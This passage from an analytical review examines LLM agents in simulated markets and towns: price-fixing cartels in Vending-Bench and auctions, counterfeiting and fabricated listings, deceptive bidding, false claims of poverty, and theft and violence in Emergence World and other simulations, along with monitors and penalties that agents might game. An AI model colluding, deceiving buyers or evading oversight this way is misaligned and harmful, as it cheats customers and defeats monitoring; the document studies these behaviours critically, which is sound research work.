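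When agents could exchange messages, sellers kept asking for more than $90, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as the competitive price. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds. But $90 is only a convention, because all five lots could sell at any price between $80 and $100.

The attempt to collude also seems to have lowered the sellers' profits. Sellers with messages earned a total of $451 on average, compared with $613 without, though the results varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. Dividing these profits by the average profit per trade suggests that about 43 of 150 possible trades happened with messages and about 79 without. Every missed trade wastes $20 of value, so sellers that insist on high prices can harm themselves as well as buyers.

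All the models tested in *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* also used a chat channel to agree on minimum prices, although their prompts did not suggest it. The auctions lasted only eight rounds, too few to show that such agreements persist.

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 simulation, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists ordering, pricing and negotiating with suppliers among the agent's tasks. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there and that the price of bottled water rose to $3.

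Models differ greatly in how often they collude. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that GPT-5.5 won its Arena round by charging lower prices. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing in AI safety* describes a case where Fable 5 refused to join a cartel but privately planned to match its competitors' prices, which a ban on explicit agreements would not prevent.

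Many of the agreements did not last. In a 2026 Arena test with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, all three agents bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, writes that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and cut its price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. Sol gave up one cent of its 65-cent margin per bottle to become the cheapest seller. Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

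The simulation's rules make such betrayals likely. The simulation ends after a year, so the threat of retaliation weakens towards the end. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's tests, also quotes a prompt from an earlier Arena test containing a threat to shut down the less profitable agents. An agent under that threat has to earn more than its competitors, which a cartel that raises everyone's profits equally doesn't help it do. A cartel that collapses at once is not an equilibrium, so the number of cartels that agents form overstates how often high prices last.

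### Bans, monitoring and fines

Fear of punishment can discourage collusion. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* attributes the model's restraint mainly to worry about bad consequences, as when it called colluding "risky and probably against the rules". Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state that deterrence requires the chance of detection times the size of the sanction to be at least the extra profit from collusion. In the earlier example, collusion earns a seller 4 more per period than competition does. If a monitor detects it in one period out of four, the sanction must be at least 16.

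Monitoring has little effect if the incentive to charge high prices is strong enough. In Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, the average trade price fell from $90.52 to $86.24 when sellers were warned that an overseer was reading their messages and that colluders would lose their trading licence. Other sellers received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if their profit margins were too low, and they traded at about $96 with or without an overseer.

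Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written ban with actual penalties in Lin and colleagues' two-product game. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played against copies of themselves and against one another, with 90 runs per condition. In the penalty condition, a program checked the firms' quantities each round and issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, and finally suspensions.

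| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini's average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the ban. Penalties lowered the score in all six combinations of models, but through frequent use. There were 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or sanction, so the threat of a fine alone was seldom enough.

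The improvement may overstate the benefit to customers, because the collusion score measures how much each firm specialises in one product and how much one firm dominates each product. The monitor penalises the same patterns, so firms can lower their score without lowering prices. For example, if each firm supplied 30 units of each product, the price would be 70, the same as under a monopoly, but the score would be 0. The monitor also looks for quantities that stay too similar, which might catch this scheme. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Measuring customers' surplus, as Lin and colleagues did, would show whether penalties lower prices.

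## Deception and falling quality in agent marketplaces

Customers of a price-fixing cartel pay too much but know what they are getting, whereas buyers in many other markets do not. A used car may have a hidden fault, and a patient can rarely tell whether an expensive treatment was necessary. Sellers in these markets can profit by delivering less than they promise.

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how a market can be ruined when buyers cannot judge quality, using the example of bad used cars, or "lemons". Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will pay only what an average car is worth. Some owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less. In the end there may be only lemons for sale, although buyers would pay enough for a good car if they could recognise one.

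### A simulated shop with hidden quality

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how LLM agents behave in such a market. In its simulated online shop, TruthMarketTwin, GPT-4o agents played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. A high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to a buyer. A low-quality one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The platform sets the price according to the advertised quality, and buyers discover the true quality only after paying.

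| Product sold | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly described | $4 | $4 | $8 |
| Low quality, honestly described | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Low quality, sold as high (counterfeit) | $6 | −$4 | $2 |

A buyer gains on average from products advertised as high quality if fewer than half of them are counterfeit. If buyers expect more counterfeits than that, they should buy only products advertised as low quality. Good products then go unsold, and each sale creates $2 of value instead of $8. This would be a degenerate equilibrium, because a seller that returned to making good products could not convince buyers of their quality.

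Buyers in TruthMarketTwin rate each purchase, and everyone can see a seller's ratings. In a second version of the market, a seller can also attach a warrant to a product by placing a deposit in escrow with the platform. The deposit for a high-quality claim is $8. A buyer who receives a low-quality product can pay $1 to challenge the claim and then receives the deposit.

If buyers challenge a false claim with probability q, a counterfeit with a warrant earns the seller an average of 6 − 8q dollars. Selling a high-quality product honestly earns $4, so deception is less profitable than honesty when q is above 0.25. A cheated buyer gains $7 from a challenge, after the fee, and so has good reason to challenge every time. If all cheated buyers do (q = 1), the seller loses $2 on each counterfeit.

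Lei and colleagues ran each version five times, with these averages per run:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine high-quality products sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low-quality products sold honestly | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Counterfeits sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

In the market with ratings alone, counterfeits did not drive out good products. They made up about 17 percent of the products advertised as high quality, so buyers still gained $2.60 on average from a product advertised that way. Most sales were honest, even though the sellers' instructions made profit their sole objective and allowed them to advertise any quality. The payoffs also favored cheating, since a seller could earn $54 per round by spending its whole production budget on counterfeits, but only $16 by making as many good products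 as possible. Bad ratings did not reduce this advantage, because buyers bought every product on offer.

Buyers were $709 better off with warrants. About $594 of this came from additional genuine high-quality products and only $127 from the fall in counterfeits. Sellers used about 92 percent of their production budgets when warrants were available and 64 percent when they were not.

The threat of losing the deposit may not be what made sellers more honest, either. The profit reported for the market with warrants is exactly what sellers would earn if all 14 counterfeits brought in the full $6 and no deposits were lost. Sellers probably sold their counterfeits without warrants, or buyers did not challenge them. Lei and colleagues point out that a rational seller would not put a warrant on counterfeits if products sell without one. The deposit works as intended only if buyers refuse products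 that are advertised as high-quality but lack a warrant. In this experiment, reading about penalties for false claims may have been enough to make GPT-4o more honest. An earlier experiment with LLM sellers and human buyers, which Lei and colleagues cite, also found less cheating under warrants.

### Sellers under pressure

In further runs, Lei and colleagues posted alarming news in a chat channel for sellers. The table shows the average number of counterfeits per run.

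| News | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| The platform has raised its fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors have cut their prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Warrants almost eliminated counterfeits in two of the three cases but made little difference in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest when pressure reduces profit margins. But the platform's prices were fixed, so the margins stayed the same and only the news was different. The number of counterfeits also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 7 in both versions of the price war.

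Sellers cheated less overall when there was bad news, with far fewer counterfeits under all three kinds than in the runs without news. The chat channel may have caused this difference, but the paper is inconsistent about whether sellers had it in the runs without news.

Much of the evidence that sellers exploit weaknesses in the rating system comes from interviews with them. In separate runs with ratings only, Lei and colleagues interviewed every seller in every round and kept the answers out of the sellers' memory. All sellers chose to switch to low quality when asked to imagine that the current round was the last and that their reputation would then be deleted. If they had many bad reviews, 63 percent said they would re-enter the market under a new identity. Only 16 percent planned to cheat during the delay before ratings become visible.

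These answers are a poor guide to how often sellers actually cheat. In the comparison without warrants, sellers made only 10 to 13 low-quality products per round after the first round, out of a possible 90, so there was no large wave of cheating in the last round. Human sellers, by contrast, tend to get worse before they leave a market. According to a study that Lei and colleagues cite, negative feedback about eBay sellers rises by 44 percent before they exit.

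The interview runs contain direct evidence of exploitation. Sellers reset their identities about 11 times per run and listed 132 counterfeits, nearly three times as many as in the other runs with ratings only. Because the results differed this much under the same rules, five runs per condition give only a rough estimate of how effective warrants are.

### Fraud without an instruction to seek profit

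Sellers that cheat after being told to maximise profit may just be following instructions. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, also tested agents without any stated objective. They simulated a market for expert services, such as medical treatment or legal advice, where four experts compete for four consumers. The experts and consumers all run on GPT-5.1.

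Each consumer is equally likely to have a large or a small problem, and only the experts can tell which. A large treatment costs the expert $6 and solves both kinds of problem. A small treatment costs $2 and solves only small problems. A solution is worth $10 to the consumer, while staying out of the market is worth $1.60. Experts post a price for each treatment. They can then cheat by giving a small treatment for a large problem, giving a large treatment for a small problem, or charging for a large treatment after giving a small one.

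In single-round markets, experts given no objective always planned to provide the small treatment and charge for the large one, as did experts told to maximise their own payoff. Telling experts to care about fairness, or about the combined payoff of expert and consumer, removed almost all of the fraud. The agents planned this fraud before they had any experience of the market, so they did not learn it from competition. But the prompt without an objective was not completely neutral, because it told the agents to find a strategy for the game and plan ahead. GPT-5.1 may have treated this as an instruction to earn as much as possible.

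Most of these markets failed, much as Akerlof's argument predicts. Experts with no stated objective charged about $5 for the small treatment and $8 for the large one. With honest treatment, a consumer would have gained $3.50 on average, more than the $1.60 from staying out, but a consumer who pays $8 for a small treatment loses $3 on average. No consumers entered, so both sides missed a worthwhile trade. Consumers entered when the experts' objective included the combined payoff, but those experts charged too little to cover their costs.

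When legal liability required experts to solve every consumer's problem, all consumers entered the market, whatever the experts' objective. Some experts still overcharged, but this only moved money from consumers to experts.

Erlei and Meub also ran markets without liability in which the same agents met for 16 rounds. In some of these markets, consumers could recognise individual experts and remember how each had served them. The table shows the agents' total income per round, out of a maximum of $24.

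| Experts' objective | Experts anonymous | Experts recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | $15 | $10 |
| None stated | $15 | $20 |
| Fairness or combined payoff | $21–22 | $21–22 |

Prices fell over the first few rounds, and most consumers began to buy. Experts that were not instructed to care about others kept planning fraud, and consumers kept returning to them. This is closer to a degenerate equilibrium than the results from single-round markets, because it persisted while the agents could see their earlier results and adapt. But when experts had no stated objective and consumers could recognise them, total income was well above the $12 that constant under-treatment would produce, so the experts that consumers chose probably treated many large problems properly.

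### Competing for customers

Competition may also make sellers more deceptive over time. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, argue that deception becomes an evolutionarily stable strategy when agents revise their own strategies to win contracts. Two agents bid for a job, and GPT-4o chooses the winner from what they write. In one of the 50 scenarios, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would need 21 days and the other would charge at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants.

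Ying and colleagues let a bidder review one session and rewrite its strategy. The prompts told bidders to persuade the client and did not mention deception. Across the six models, bidders made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of sessions before the revision and in 90 to 98 percent afterwards. The share of sessions they won rose much more, from 2 to 10 percent before the revision to 20 to 48 percent afterwards.

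Deception did not emerge from competition in this experiment, since nearly all bidders were already deceptive. The rise in wins is also hard to interpret because, before the revision, neither the first nor the second bidder won more than 10 percent of sessions with any model, although the client's prompt asked for a winner each time.

The experiment does not test evolutionary stability either. That would require an invasion test, which adds a few honest bidders to a population of deceptive ones to see whether they spread or die out. A neutral control like the one in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* would also help, because rewriting a strategy may make it more deceptive even when winning brings no reward.

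In a smaller test that explicitly allowed deception, Ying and colleagues told some bidders to improve their strategies through honesty and others through deception, then tried the revised strategies in nine new scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max won every time with deceptive strategies, while Qwen3-Max won 67 percent of the time with an honesty-guided one. Even with honesty guidance, Gemini and Kimi K2 made false claims in about 40 percent of their turns in the original scenarios. The client could not check these claims, and there was no later round in which to punish them.

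El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models directly on what an audience prefers. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products, with instructions to stay true to the product description. Twenty simulated customers chose between the pitches, and El and Zou trained the model on the winning pitch. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. They did the same for campaign speeches and social media posts.

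The paper's summary links a 6.3 percent increase in sales to a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. With the first method, Llama's sales rose by 6.3 percent and misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent. With the second, misrepresentation rose by 14.0 percent, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, or about three more per thousand. Repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, so this increase of 0.32 points could be chance.

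Other results were larger but less consistent. The share of social media posts with invented figures rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for Qwen under the second method, but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent for Llama. On average, with a different simulated audience, misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 18 percent, but invented figures in campaign speeches did not increase.

The commercial advantage was clearer. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 choices, so sellers have a reason to train their models this way even if it sometimes makes them less truthful.

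Instructions to be honest can also fail badly. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models write listings for products from real catalogues. The models knew only some of each product's features and could see competitors' listings. When the prompt told them to be honest but also pressed them to win or to match their rivals, they had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 percent. The fabrication rate is the share of added features that the product's record does not support. El and Zou counted misleading pitches, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

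Fabrication depended on the structure of the market as well as the prompt. It was negligible when a merchant had a distinctive product, but rose sharply when many merchants sold nearly the same thing. Sellers of near-identical goods can hardly stand out by listing only true features. This increase is more direct evidence that competition itself encourages deception than the high rates in Ying and colleagues' experiment, which did not vary the instructions or the competition.

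### Why agent buyers fail to enforce quality

Fraud would pay less if buyers avoided sellers that had a reason to cheat. Erlei and Meub tested whether buyers do this when experts must charge for the treatment they give, which lets a consumer predict an expert's choice by comparing the profit on each treatment. In single-round markets, experts with no stated objective charged about $4 for the small treatment and $7 for the large one. They made $2 on the small treatment and $1 on the large one, so they had a reason to give everyone the small treatment. A consumer would gain $1 on average if they did, less than the $1.60 from staying out. All consumers entered anyway, apparently because the prices looked low.

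Recognising experts did not reliably help consumers either. With self-interested experts, consumers earned a total of $55 over 16 rounds when they could recognise the experts and $160 when they could not. Staying out of the market would have earned them $102. With experts that had no stated objective, recognition raised consumers' earnings from $103 to $184. A reputation system protects buyers only if they use it to avoid bad sellers, and these consumers often returned to experts that had cost them money.

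Sellers can also deceive buyers by inventing features. When Yang and colleagues showed four models an honest listing and an embellished listing for the same product, every model chose the embellished one at least 80 percent of the time. An honest seller in such a market loses customers before anyone can rate the product.

Quality can fall even without deception if buyers reward something other than quality. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study trade between agents. Agents acting for customers search for businesses such as restaurants, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The best models came close to the highest possible welfare when the search results were ideal, but did much worse as the market grew. All models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to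 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. A business facing such customers would gain more by spending on faster replies than on better service.

### Penalties based on complaints

Escrow works only if someone can establish whether a claim was true. A platform often cannot do this, for instance when a seller describes a fabric as organic. It does receive complaints, but some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that uses only this imperfect signal. After each round, a seller's reputation, which runs from 0 to 1, recovers a little and then falls by

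c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where r is the seller's current reputation, D is the complaint rate and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The tolerance τ is 0.075, so a seller with complaints from 5 percent of buyers loses nothing. If 17.5 percent complain, the excess is 0.10. With λ = 3.6, the seller then loses 0.10c if its reputation is near 0 and 0.46c if it is near 1. Trusted sellers receive the harsher penalty because buyers examine their claims less carefully, so the same lie leads to fewer complaints. Yang and colleagues assumed how quickly complaints decline with reputation and did not measure it.

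In simulations with 30 merchants, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule. They kept 91 percent under a strong penalty without a tolerance, because mistaken complaints lowered their reputation. Sellers that fabricated features lost reputation and therefore customers, which protected buyers even when the sellers kept lying.

The penalty alone hardly changed what merchants wrote. They became more honest only when they received a note, after their reputation fell, to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what might have reduced either. When the note stayed in memory for the rest of the run, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two models. An unrelated note given at the same times had almost no effect. When the note did not stay in memory, merchants started fabricating again once their reputation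 had recovered.

A seller might try to evade the penalty by lying only as much as the tolerance allows. Models instructed to do this misjudged the limit and lost reputation, but a seller that calculated more carefully could deceive buyers slightly without being penalized. The rule also fails if misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones. A platform can add the note only to agents whose prompts it controls, and many sellers will bring their own agents.

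## Coercion, disorder and collapse in simulated towns

In some simulated towns, agents can rob a competitor or burn down its shop. A dishonest seller in TruthMarketTwin can pass off a low-quality product as a good one, but it cannot do either of these things. Agents live in the towns for days or weeks, and in the harsher towns they die when they run out of energy. Such a town can fail in more ways than a market can, and it is harder to judge because no single payoff measures how well its residents are doing.

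### The first towns

Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford built Smallville, the first well-known town of LLM agents, in 2023. Each resident kept a stream of memories, scored them by importance and regularly drew conclusions from them. The residents formed believable social relationships, but they had few possible actions and could not die, and runs lasted one to seven simulated days. In 2024, Altera AI's Project Sid placed much larger populations in Minecraft for four hours, or 12 days of game time. Its agents took on specialised roles, managed resources together and spread cultural norms, including religion.

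*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) points out that both projects had only soft norms, so a community's decision could not irreversibly change its world. Both also used models from a single company. Newer simulations tie survival more closely to what agents do. In *The Energy Society* (2026), for example, agents spend energy on all the text they generate, regain it through jobs or donations, and shut down when they run out.

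### How Emergence World works

Emergence World, built by the start-up Emergence AI, is a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 possible actions. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of it for 15 days each. Each copy had ten agents, with the same set of roles, rules and starting resources. Four copies each used a single model for all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini.

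Each agent constantly loses energy and dies when it has none left. To recharge, it must go home and spend credits, the town's currency. Agents start with three credits each. They can get more through gifts, by stealing up to ten at a time, or by presenting their achievements to the other agents, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also punch one another or set fire to a building, which closes it for four hours. At the town hall, a proposal with 70 percent support can change the rules, create an agent or remove one.

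The rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the prompt also gives agents reasons to commit them. One of their needs is "Influence", which they can restore by writing good articles or by asserting social dominance, for instance by punching or intimidating someone. The same passage adds that physical violence is criminal. The agent with the role of conflict mediator is even told to use physical confrontations to create real stakes. Akkil and colleagues included the criminal actions deliberately, to create moral dilemmas. They did not determine how often agents would commit crimes, however, and the same prompts produced very different towns:

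| World | Survivors out of 10 | Violations as a share of actions | Votes on proposals | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0% | 332 votes, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Grok | 0 | 4.6% | Few proposals, high approval | 0 |
| Gemini | 10 | 5.3% | 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | No votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | About 1.4% | Most votes of all, approval near 55% | 15 |

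These figures come from one representative run per world. Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and saw the same broad outcome, but the numbers varied. To save money, they used smaller models instead of each company's best, and Grok ran without step-by-step reasoning. The results are therefore not a ranking of the companies' models.

Emergence AI's blog post *Emergence World* gives different totals from the paper, and news outlets repeated the post's figures. For the mixed world, the post reports 352 crimes, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The breakdown is the better source because it records what each agent did.

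### Lasting crime, early death and near-unanimous votes

The Gemini world comes closest to a degenerate equilibrium. Crime continued at a nearly constant rate for all 15 days, even though the agents added 12 articles to their constitution. This meets the test of persistence as far as a single run can. The outcome was also unintended, since the same prompts led to no crime among Claude agents.

It is harder to establish how much the crimes harmed the agents. A thief gains what its victim loses, and a fire closes a building to everyone. But all ten agents survived, and credits were distributed about as evenly as in the Claude world. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one agent owns everything, was 0.51 in the Gemini world and 0.48 in the Claude world. Gemini agents also gave one another more credits, 1.40 per agent per day compared with 0.81. The world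 would clearly count as degenerate if the same agents kept gaining from crime while others kept losing, but these aggregate figures don't show whether that happened.

In the Grok world, violence began within hours. An agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, who hit back within the same minute. About an hour later, a third, Flora, threatened Anchor and stole its credits. Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. Similar chains of retaliation continued until the whole population was dead, within four days. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities, though the Grok agents turned to crime within hours.

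The Grok agents' world collapsed before it could settle into an equilibrium. Retaliation sustained itself for only a few days before the town was empty. It is unclear whether violence killed the agents. Residents of Emergence World die only if they run out of energy or if the others vote to remove them, and the Gemini agents all survived despite a higher rate of violations. Theft can starve a victim by taking the credits it needs to recharge. But one Grok agent kept announcing that it was dying and begging for a single credit while it held about 15, and it never recharged. Failing to recharge when they could may have contributed to the agents' deaths as much as crime did.

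The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crime, but according to Emergence AI, they all died within seven days because they did not take the actions they needed to survive. Gizmodo reports that they made only two proposals in that time. The outcome was terrible and unintended, but it was not a social equilibrium, because each agent could have used its first three credits to recharge whatever the other nine did. A social trap might have developed later, since further credits depend on grants that other residents vote for, and one diligent agent in a passive town might not have found any voters.

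Akkil and colleagues label only the Grok world a collapse. They call the GPT-5-mini world dysfunctional and the mixed world complex. But their criterion for collapse is that fewer than half the agents remain before the 15 days are over, and all three worlds meet it.

The Claude world had no crime and no deaths, but 98 percent of its votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues consider anything above 85 percent a sign of rubber-stamping. The voting rule probably explains part of the 98 percent. A proposal's author counts as a supporter, so a proposal passes automatically once six of the other nine agents approve it. Agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7, which suggests that voting usually ended at that point, before up to three possible opponents had voted. In any case, agreement is harmful only if agents agree on harmful rules. The rules they adopted included a tax on inactive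 agents and a requirement that public research claims be testable, and vote counts don't establish whether these made anyone worse off.

A more worrying pattern in the Claude world was begging under false pretences. Agents told one neighbour after another that they had no credits left and would shut down, although the town's records showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such claims in the Claude world, seven in the mixed world, four in the Grok world and three in the Gemini world. A lie told to five neighbours counts as five claims, and the Claude agents' claims came from only a few episodes, so they do not amount to an established way of living off others. The study's automated check found no deception in this world before the tenth day, so a test of a few days would have missed it. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo,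 2026) ranked Claude first, which fits the figures on crime and survival but not those on honesty.

In the mixed world, crime rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation, based on Emergence AI's post, is that seven of the ten agents had died. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations, and Mira eventually cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Removing these two agents would have ended most of the crime, so it was closer to individual misconduct than to a social equilibrium.

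The deaths were harder to reverse. The survivors approved a proposal to create a new agent, designed a procedure for welcoming it and published a letter to it, but the agent never appeared.

### How the surrounding population changes behaviour

The mixed world also shows how the same model behaves among different neighbours. The table gives violations as a share of each model's actions.

| Model | Among copies of itself | In the mixed world |
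|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues think that Grok agents broke fewer rules because most of their neighbours rarely broke any. This is plausible because violence can multiply among agents that all retaliate, while a neighbour that does not hit back ends the fight.

Differences in roles may explain part of the drop. In the mixed world, the three Grok agents were the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. The conflict mediator and the resource strategist, who both took part in the Grok world's first fights, ran on Gemini there. The model does matter within a given role. The risk researcher broke rules in 3.6 percent of its actions when it ran on Grok in the all-Grok world, and in 0.07 percent when it ran on Claude in the mixed world.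 To isolate the effect of the neighbours, one would have to compare Grok agents in the same three roles in both worlds.

The Gemini average combines very different rates of rule-breaking by three agents. Flora broke a rule in 7.8 percent of its actions, Mira in 3.1 percent, and Anchor in only 0.6 percent, although Anchor was the conflict mediator.

Claude's behaviour received the most attention in the press. Emergence AI wrote that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed world, and IFLScience wrote that Claude committed "a few violent crimes". According to the paper, Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, and none was a punch. One agent, Kade, committed all three, threatening Flora once and stealing from it twice after Flora had burned Kade's home and the public library twice each. The other Claude agent, Lovely, broke no rules.

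Three acts of revenge against one arsonist are weak evidence that Claude agents pick up their neighbours' habits. Claude agents also seem to have been more honest in the mixed world, where they told none of the confirmed lies, although those living only with other Claude agents had told most of the confirmed lies about credits.

An invasion test would be more informative than a town that is mixed from the start. Researchers could add two Gemini agents to a Claude town with established rules, and two Claude agents to a Gemini town with established crime. If crime in the Gemini town continued after the newcomers arrived, and perhaps they took part in it, there would be better reason to call the pattern an equilibrium.

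### Scarcity, plenty and aggression

*TerraLingua* has more repeated runs than Emergence World, with five for each of its eight conditions. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, where they search for food. They can give energy to their neighbours or take it from them, spend energy on offspring, and leave notes that others can read and change. Agents die after 100 steps, or sooner if they run out of energy. A run ends after 3,000 steps or when all the agents are dead. All agents run on a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, which is much smaller than the leading models.

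In most conditions, the agents had random personalities, with traits for dominance and honesty meant to offset the models' tendency to cooperate. Hostile acts were still rare in all eight conditions, even though food was scarce in seven. When one agent took energy from another, the victim took some back and warned that it would defend itself, and the aggressor moved away.

Deception was also rare, but one agent left a note falsely warning of sparse food in the south. It wrote in its private reasoning that it hoped others would avoid the area and leave it "a clear path". In another case, notes ordered everyone to report to "command hubs". Other notes then called for independence, and fewer than 200 steps after the first order, new notes threatened anyone who collaborated without permission. Neither side had established a lasting order by then.

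Agents were more aggressive when food was abundant, with 0.093 cases per agent by an automated count. Within communities, they also defended territory and punished intruders more often. *TerraLingua* attributes this to weaker survival pressure, which left agents free to guard an area instead of cooperating. But the agents with abundant food also saw their last 20 steps instead of only the current one, which may have made it easier to hold a grudge. The condition that combined this longer memory with scarce food would be a fairer comparison.

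The average length of runs shows that plenty did not protect populations from dying out:

| Condition | Average steps before the run ended |
|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, short memory, readable notes | 1,671 |
| As standard, but agents cannot read notes | 2,251 |
| As standard, but with longer memory | 755 |
| Longer memory and abundant food | 419 |
| As standard, but the prompt encourages creativity | 108 |

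Longer memory alone cut the average by more than half, perhaps because the extra text overloaded a fairly small model. The populations that could not read notes were the most aggressive, with 0.12 cases per agent, but they lasted longest. In Emergence World, too, the Gemini agents broke the rules most often but outlived the far more peaceful GPT-5-mini agents.

The agents that were encouraged to be creative wrote almost ten notes each but seldom looked for food or reproduced, and their populations died out after about one lifetime. Offspring resemble a public good in that the population needs them to last, but producing them uses a parent's energy without prolonging its life. But the creative agents probably neglected reproduction because their instructions directed their attention elsewhere, rather than because they were free-riding.

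Extreme scarcity can provoke attacks that milder scarcity does not. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. The LLM agents received no goal, but they learned from the prompt that they could share energy or kill a neighbour and take its energy. In a simulation with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents never attacked.

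Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent uses one unit per step when standing still, so two peaceful agents can live for about 20 steps each, while a killer can live for about 40. An attack transfers the victim's remaining energy to the killer but adds none to the total. The table shows how often agents attacked or shared, and what happened when the prompt also described them as players in a simulation game.

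| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |

Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's lower attack rate in the "game" as a sign that its attacks otherwise reflect a genuine survival instinct. The evidence for this is thin, because all the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model and prompt. GPT-4o would then have attacked once with the game prompt and five times with the other, and a difference at least this large arises by chance about 8 percent of the time. The effect, if real, could also mean that the model's behaviour depends heavily on how the prompt describes the situation. That would matter for Emergence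 World too, whose prompt describes a civilisation and mentions violence as a source of influence.

Both agents in these trials soon die whatever they do, so no lasting pattern can form. But the trials suggest that scarcity and aggression have no simple relation. Where some food was available, as in most of *TerraLingua*'s conditions, agents could gain more by searching for it or cooperating than by fighting.

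### A town that abandons two of its districts

A town can also settle into a bad arrangement without any violence or deaths. In Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, 225 agents choose where to live among nine districts with room for 50 residents each. A resident's satisfaction depends on the district's density ρ, the share of places that are occupied:

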